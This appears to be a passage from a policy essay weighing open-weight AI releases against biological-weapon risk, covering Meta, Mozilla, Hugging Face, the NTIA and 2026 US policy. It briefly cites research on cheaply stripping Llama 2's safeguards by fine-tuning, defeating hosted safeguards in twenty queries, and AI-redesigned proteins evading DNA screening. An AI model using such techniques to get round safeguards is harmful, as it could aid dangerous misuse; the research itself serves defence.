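Zuckerberg also offers some oversight. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is a real change from the April framework, which left the decision to company executives. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors. He acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled", and recommends an industry-wide version of the process. He also wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can find weaknesses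 early. That amounts to review before release, but no outside body could block a release. He warns that the United States could lose its lead if its models were delayed by even a month.

Critics have mostly attacked another part of the essay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked how Meta or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He wants governments to facilitate a pause. Zuckerberg's answer in the essay is that the most dangerous outcome would be a single company keeping a powerful model to itself. But Aguirre's objection is about controlling AI itself, and someone could reject it and still doubt that Zuckerberg's argument works for pathogens.

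### Whether computing power can stop an outbreak

Zuckerberg supports the balance-of-power argument with thought experiments about lawyers, hackers and businesses. In each, anyone who alone had superintelligence would dominate, but everyone is better off if everyone has it. He doesn't extend them to biology, where they work much less well. Knowing how a virus works doesn't immunise anybody, whereas a defender who finds a software flaw also learns how to fix it, and the fix can reach millions of machines within hours.

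Greater computing power would have helped most with designing the COVID-19 vaccines, which was already the quickest part of the process. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Most of the eleven months in between went on testing and manufacturing, and distribution took much longer.

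After COVID-19, governments and vaccine developers adopted a target of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that could be too slow, because an outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about a millionfold in that time if nothing slowed it. Distancing, masks and existing drugs would slow it, but they don't depend on having more computing power than the attacker.

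Zuckerberg's argument is stronger if defenders use their advantage before an attack. AI could help them look for new pathogens in sewage, design vaccines against whole families of viruses, and build factories that can switch products quickly. By calling for faster drug approval, Zuckerberg also recognises that computing power alone isn't enough. But safety then depends on whether governments have made these preparations, and they may not have, even if defenders have more computing power.

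An attacker may not need much computing power. Spammers and Meta's filters compete every day, so the side with more resources can keep winning. But someone who needs a model's help to make a pathogen might need only a few weeks of answers from one computer. Those answers can't be taken back, however much computing power government data centres have, and the authorities may not know there is anyone to look for.

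### Controlling materials instead of knowledge

Zuckerberg's proposal to control materials is more promising. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check both the customer and the sequence. A government can inspect a few hundred suppliers far more easily than it can police every copy of a file.

In practice the checks have performed badly. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a test, with the FBI's knowledge, in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that screening software often missed dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After the makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. So the checks can improve quickly, but only at suppliers that use them.

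Zuckerberg may well be right that materials are easier to control than knowledge, but Meta hasn't made publishing its models conditional on anyone controlling those materials. If DNA screening is supposed to make a capable open model safe, a cautious developer would want reliable screening in place before release.

### Adjusting after harm appears

The main reason to doubt Zuckerberg's plan to wait and see is the claim that releasing model weights can't be undone, which he doesn't mention in the essay. If a released model proved harmful, Meta could decline to publish its next one, but it couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

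The plan has some merit because society can adjust almost everything except the released weights. After a failed attack, an alarmed government could still tighten DNA screening, restrict laboratory equipment or stockpile drugs. Waiting is easiest to defend for chemical weapons, which his phrase "harmful compounds" fits best. A poisoning can be terrible, but it doesn't spread from person to person, and everyone else would have a warning.

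The first clear example of harm from a contagious pathogen could be a pandemic. Meta promises to update its safety report if one of its models is involved in a major incident, but it has no rule for published weights like the federal rule that halts a pathogen experiment once it proves too dangerous.

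## Mozilla and Hugging Face: openness as a safety measure

Zuckerberg's argument depends on who has more computing power. Mozilla and Hugging Face argue instead that openness itself makes AI safer, because outsiders who can examine a model will find problems its developer missed or preferred not to publish. Both accept that people can misuse open models. Hugging Face also hosts model files, so it has had to decide which ones to take down.

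### The statement before the Bletchley summit

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared at the end of October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments at that summit said they were especially worried about the misuse of advanced AI in biotechnology and cybersecurity.

The statement's 1,821 signatories include LeCun, Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. A group this varied could agree only on something general. The signatories say they have "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", so signing did not commit anyone to publishing the weights of every model.

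The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models, but say the same is true of proprietary technology. They reject as "naive at best, dangerous at worst" the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against harm to whole societies. Supporters of pathogen-style controls don't need to defend that idea, because they want a public body to review the most capable models, which could leave thousands of weaker ones open. The signatories also warn that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power, but they don't say whether review before release would be the wrong kind. Mozilla's own post from November 2023, *A Third Way on AI*, is clearer. It dismisses licences for large language models, arguing that they would increase concentration and might make the risks worse.

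The statement aims to speed up understanding of AI's risks through independent research, increase public scrutiny by helping regulators monitor large systems, and make it easier for new developers of responsible AI to enter the field. Openness clearly helps research. Gopal and colleagues could measure how cheaply people can strip a model's safeguards because Llama 2's weights were public. Other researchers used Llama 2 to develop a way of extracting part of a closed model, which Hugging Face cites as a case of finding an attack before anyone could use it widely. But as the NTIA pointed out, attackers can learn from the same experiments, because open and closed models often share weaknesses.

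The signatories conclude that openness is "an antidote, not a poison". Their reasoning suits a model that gives bad medical advice or discriminates against job applicants, because outsiders can find the fault and most users will want the corrected version. The signatories don't mention biological weapons or the fact that nobody can recall published weights, and their reasoning works poorly for both. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would be working properly for a malicious user. Outsiders might discover the danger sooner if the weights were public, but an attacker would have no reason to install a safer version.

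### What Mozilla asked of the US government

Mozilla made a more specific case in 2024, when it and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, organised *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, a letter to the Commerce Secretary with nearly 50 signatories. The signatories "do not claim that openness is always beneficial", but they want officials to judge open models by their marginal risk. They oppose broad export controls, which they say may be impractical and may be unconstitutional. American courts have treated computer source code as protected speech, though one court later withdrew its ruling. It is less obvious that people exchange ideas through model weights than through source code.

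The letter's one reference to biological risk is in a footnote, which quotes Stanford researchers' view that the best place to intervene may be downstream of the model, for instance by checking who buys biological sequences. Two years later, Zuckerberg made a similar case for controlling materials. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins had asked the government to consider narrowly targeted export controls, so the two sides disagreed less than it might seem. Mozilla (2024) nevertheless announced the letter by accusing companies that cite fears about misuse of having "a clear agenda to stifle competition", and LeCun has made a similar accusation.

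That September, Mozilla addressed the release of model weights directly in comments on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. One objective in the draft was for developers to manage the risk of misuse before deploying a model. Mozilla (2024) called this objective "fundamentally misaligned with the open-source AI ecosystem", because open projects may publish their weights throughout development and someone else usually deploys the model. This objection is fair for small collaborative projects but less persuasive for the models that worry biosecurity researchers, since most of these are developed by a single company that decides when to release the finished weights.

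Mozilla acknowledged that once someone runs a model locally, the original developer has "no insight or control", and it thought that collecting data on such use would probably violate users' privacy. It asked NIST to describe "gradients of access", from a chat window to a full download, and the risks of each. Supporters of controls could build on this, because a download is the step that nobody can reverse. Mozilla also suggested that NIST define misuse as a breach of the model's licence or terms of service. This is less useful, because help with a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if the licence didn't forbid it.

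### When Hugging Face thinks open weights are riskier

Hugging Face gave the NTIA a more technical answer in March 2024. It argued that a model, open or closed, adds to a risk when it creates a new method of attack or makes attacks cheaper, and the attackers couldn't build a suitable model themselves. Open weights can then be riskier than a hosted service if three more conditions hold:

- the attack requires fine-tuning that the service doesn't offer
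- software can easily recognise malicious output
- the service's safeguards withstand basic attempts to get around them

Good safeguards count towards the risk of open weights because hosting a model only protects people if the host can recognise misuse and stop it. If nobody can tell malicious code from ordinary code, a company gains little by watching what its users write.

Biology meets these conditions in part. A request to re-create a pandemic virus is easy to recognise, but a beginner's question about whether a laboratory step has worked looks innocent. Hosted safeguards were also weak in 2024, and Hugging Face cited a paper on defeating them in twenty queries. Meta's hosted model Muse Spark has since scored 98% on Meta's test of whether a model refuses biological weapons questions or answers them safely. As hosted safeguards improve, open weights become riskier relative to hosting,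 even if the open models themselves stay the same.

The conditions also leave out protections that don't depend on recognising a single bad answer. A host can detect a pattern over several months, keep records for investigators and close an account. Hugging Face acknowledges elsewhere in the comment that hosts can monitor users and revoke access, but adds that people can easily get around blocks.

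The NTIA had also asked which risks were most severe and which were most likely. Hugging Face named non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures or videos of people who haven't agreed to them, as "the most serious and pressing risk factor", citing the problem's novelty, scale and severity, and the difference that openness makes. The choice was defensible because such images were already hurting people, and nobody had shown that a model had helped with a biological attack. But Hugging Face gave one answer to two questions and didn't rank biological weapons, even though a small chance of a pandemic could be worse than a common harm.

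By making this choice, it also concedes part of the case for controls. Openness presumably makes intimate imagery worse because people can retrain an image model as they like and run it without monitoring. The claim about biological misuse relies on the same two facts.

Hugging Face noted that the most worrying models were far smaller than the proposed thresholds for dangerous AI, and that a moderately funded group could train one from scratch. It therefore wanted policy to target uses and to cover both open and closed models. It opposed thresholds based on a single measure, such as the computing power used in training, and recommended starting with voluntary reporting. Rules on uses make sense for intimate imagery because the law can punish those who make and share it. They add much less protection against biological weapons, which are already illegal almost everywhere. One more offence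 is unlikely to deter someone willing to kill thousands of people, so a useful policy has to make the attack harder to carry out.

Hugging Face came closest to discussing biology near the end of its comment, where it gave biosecurity in protein design as an example of a field where carefully tailored policies can benefit both openness and security. The article it cited, by the scientists David Baker and George Church, recommended keeping records of the DNA sequences that laboratories order, which is again a control on materials. Hugging Face also wrote that in high-risk settings "existing controls on information flow should apply", and that specialised models should follow the practices of their own field. This could mean quite strict rules for a model trained on pathogen data, but Hugging Face didn't specify them.

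Its most useful suggestion for biology is to limit access to the data people would need to fine-tune a model for harm. This adds a layer of protection that would keep working after a model's release, and it could have slowed the outsiders who fine-tuned Evo on data missing from its original training. But much of the relevant biological data is already public.

### What a platform can take back

Hugging Face responds to the objection that releasing weights is irreversible by arguing that a platform can still do a lot afterwards, though it doesn't claim that anyone can recall them. The platform can add a warning, steer users to a safer model, restrict downloads to approved people or delete the files, "drastically reducing availability". Hugging Face has limited the use of GPT-4chan, a model prone to producing harassing text, and of models that copied people's voices or likenesses without consent.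 It also argues that a company may hesitate to withdraw a closed model that is built into a popular product.

Hugging Face can use these powers only on its own platform. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent in December 2023, so the model remains available as long as enough people who downloaded it keep sharing it. Those copies would survive if Hugging Face deleted Mixtral from its servers. Hugging Face concedes that updating or removing such models often depends on "alternative communication channels" and on action wherever people use them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives Mixtral as its example and concludes that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed".

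Copies can also spread without a torrent, because anyone who has downloaded a model can upload it somewhere else. Hugging Face has checked whether two models are identical by comparing their hashes, short codes calculated from a file. Even slight fine-tuning changes the hash, so this check wouldn't find an altered copy. The NTIA's point that takedown requests work better against very large models is less reassuring now that a model the size of Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers.

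A partial withdrawal prevents some harms better than others. If most people who would have made abusive images give up when a model disappears from the main website, most of the abuse probably stops. But a biological attack takes only one group, and having to find a torrent won't deter people who are prepared to spend months in a laboratory.

Hugging Face also described ways to limit access from the start. Developers can approve each download and make users sign an agreement not to share the weights, though Meta's first Llama leaked within about a week under a similar arrangement. A stronger option is an isolated virtual machine, where researchers can examine every part of a model without taking a copy away. This is much closer to a secure laboratory, but Hugging Face warned that it takes a lot of computing power and staff time. The platform's general rules in 2024 were much looser, requiring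 documentation only for models with more than 10,000 downloads, when there would be too many copies to realistically recall.

### The NTIA's verdict and US policy since

After receiving 332 comments, the NTIA recommended in July 2024 that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* welcomed the recommendation.

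The NTIA wanted officials to monitor the risks, set thresholds and prepare to act if models crossed them. Closed models would provide early warning, because open models tend to match them later. The agency called this lag the "policymaking runway". Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap in biology is similar, a government would have only about half a year to test a closed model, agree that open models with its abilities would be too dangerous to publish, and write a rule.

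A table in an appendix to the NTIA's report illustrates how a threshold for weapons might work. Officials would assess how much training someone still needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If an average adult could make the weapon even though its materials are heavily regulated, the only response listed is to restrict models. If making it took a specialised master's degree and the materials were legally unrestricted but sold only by specialist suppliers, officials could restrict either models or materials. For weapons that only people with doctorates could make, the table never lists restricting open weights as a response.

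That last choice now looks less safe. The NTIA believed that no model in 2024 helped more with such weapons than the internet did, but later trials have found that models improve the plans of biologists with PhDs. Under the NTIA's example, protection against those biologists would depend mainly on controlling materials.

In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the NTIA's report, and his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models that July. An executive order in June 2026 then introduced voluntary government testing before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the resulting framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess,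 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

The government now tests closed models, whose developers could still correct a mistake, and exempts open models, whose developers couldn't. Pathogen-style controls would do nearly the reverse. Testing closed models first makes some sense because they are usually ahead, but the results will protect people from open models only if someone acts on them before the open models catch up. The framework also covers only hacking ability, so a closed model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would escape review.

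Chinese open-weight models also remained available. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the United States had not imposed a blanket ban on them. Khawam (2026) wrote in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

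### The July 2026 letter

Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. AI News (2026) reported that they were among the first two dozen signatories. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The letter came out after the release of Kimi, an open-weight model from China. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies presented open weights as essential to American leadership. Executives were also campaigning against a possible US ban on Chinese models, and Fortune (2026) described Nvidia head Jensen Huang's sharing of the letter on X as part of that dispute. Willison interpreted the letter more broadly, as an attempt to stop the government from limiting open models in the name of safety.

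The signatories concede more than those of 2023 did about the difficulty of recalling a model. "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", they write, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They deny that this justifies a ban, because hackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". In biology, that standard has the same weakness as Zuckerberg's plan to wait and see, but the signatories don't mention biology.

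The reply is a good one for cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, so wide access gives useful tools to people who need them. A company can attack a copy of its own network, see what fails and repair it. The NTIA had made a similar argument in 2024, though it noted that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

The case for wide access is weaker in biology. Specialised laboratories, vaccine makers and health agencies do most of the defensive work, and a government could give them vetted access to a dangerous model without publishing it. Vetting would probably exclude some capable scientists, especially in poorer countries. Simulating attacks is a bigger problem, because the closest equivalent to attacking your own network would be making a more dangerous pathogen to test a vaccine against. US agencies are not allowed to fund that kind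 of gain-of-function research.

The reply does work for the software that screens DNA orders. In 2025, a Microsoft-led team used openly available protein-design tools to expose weaknesses in the software, and its makers then fixed many of them. But instead of publishing the most sensitive data and code, the team gave them to a biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see them.
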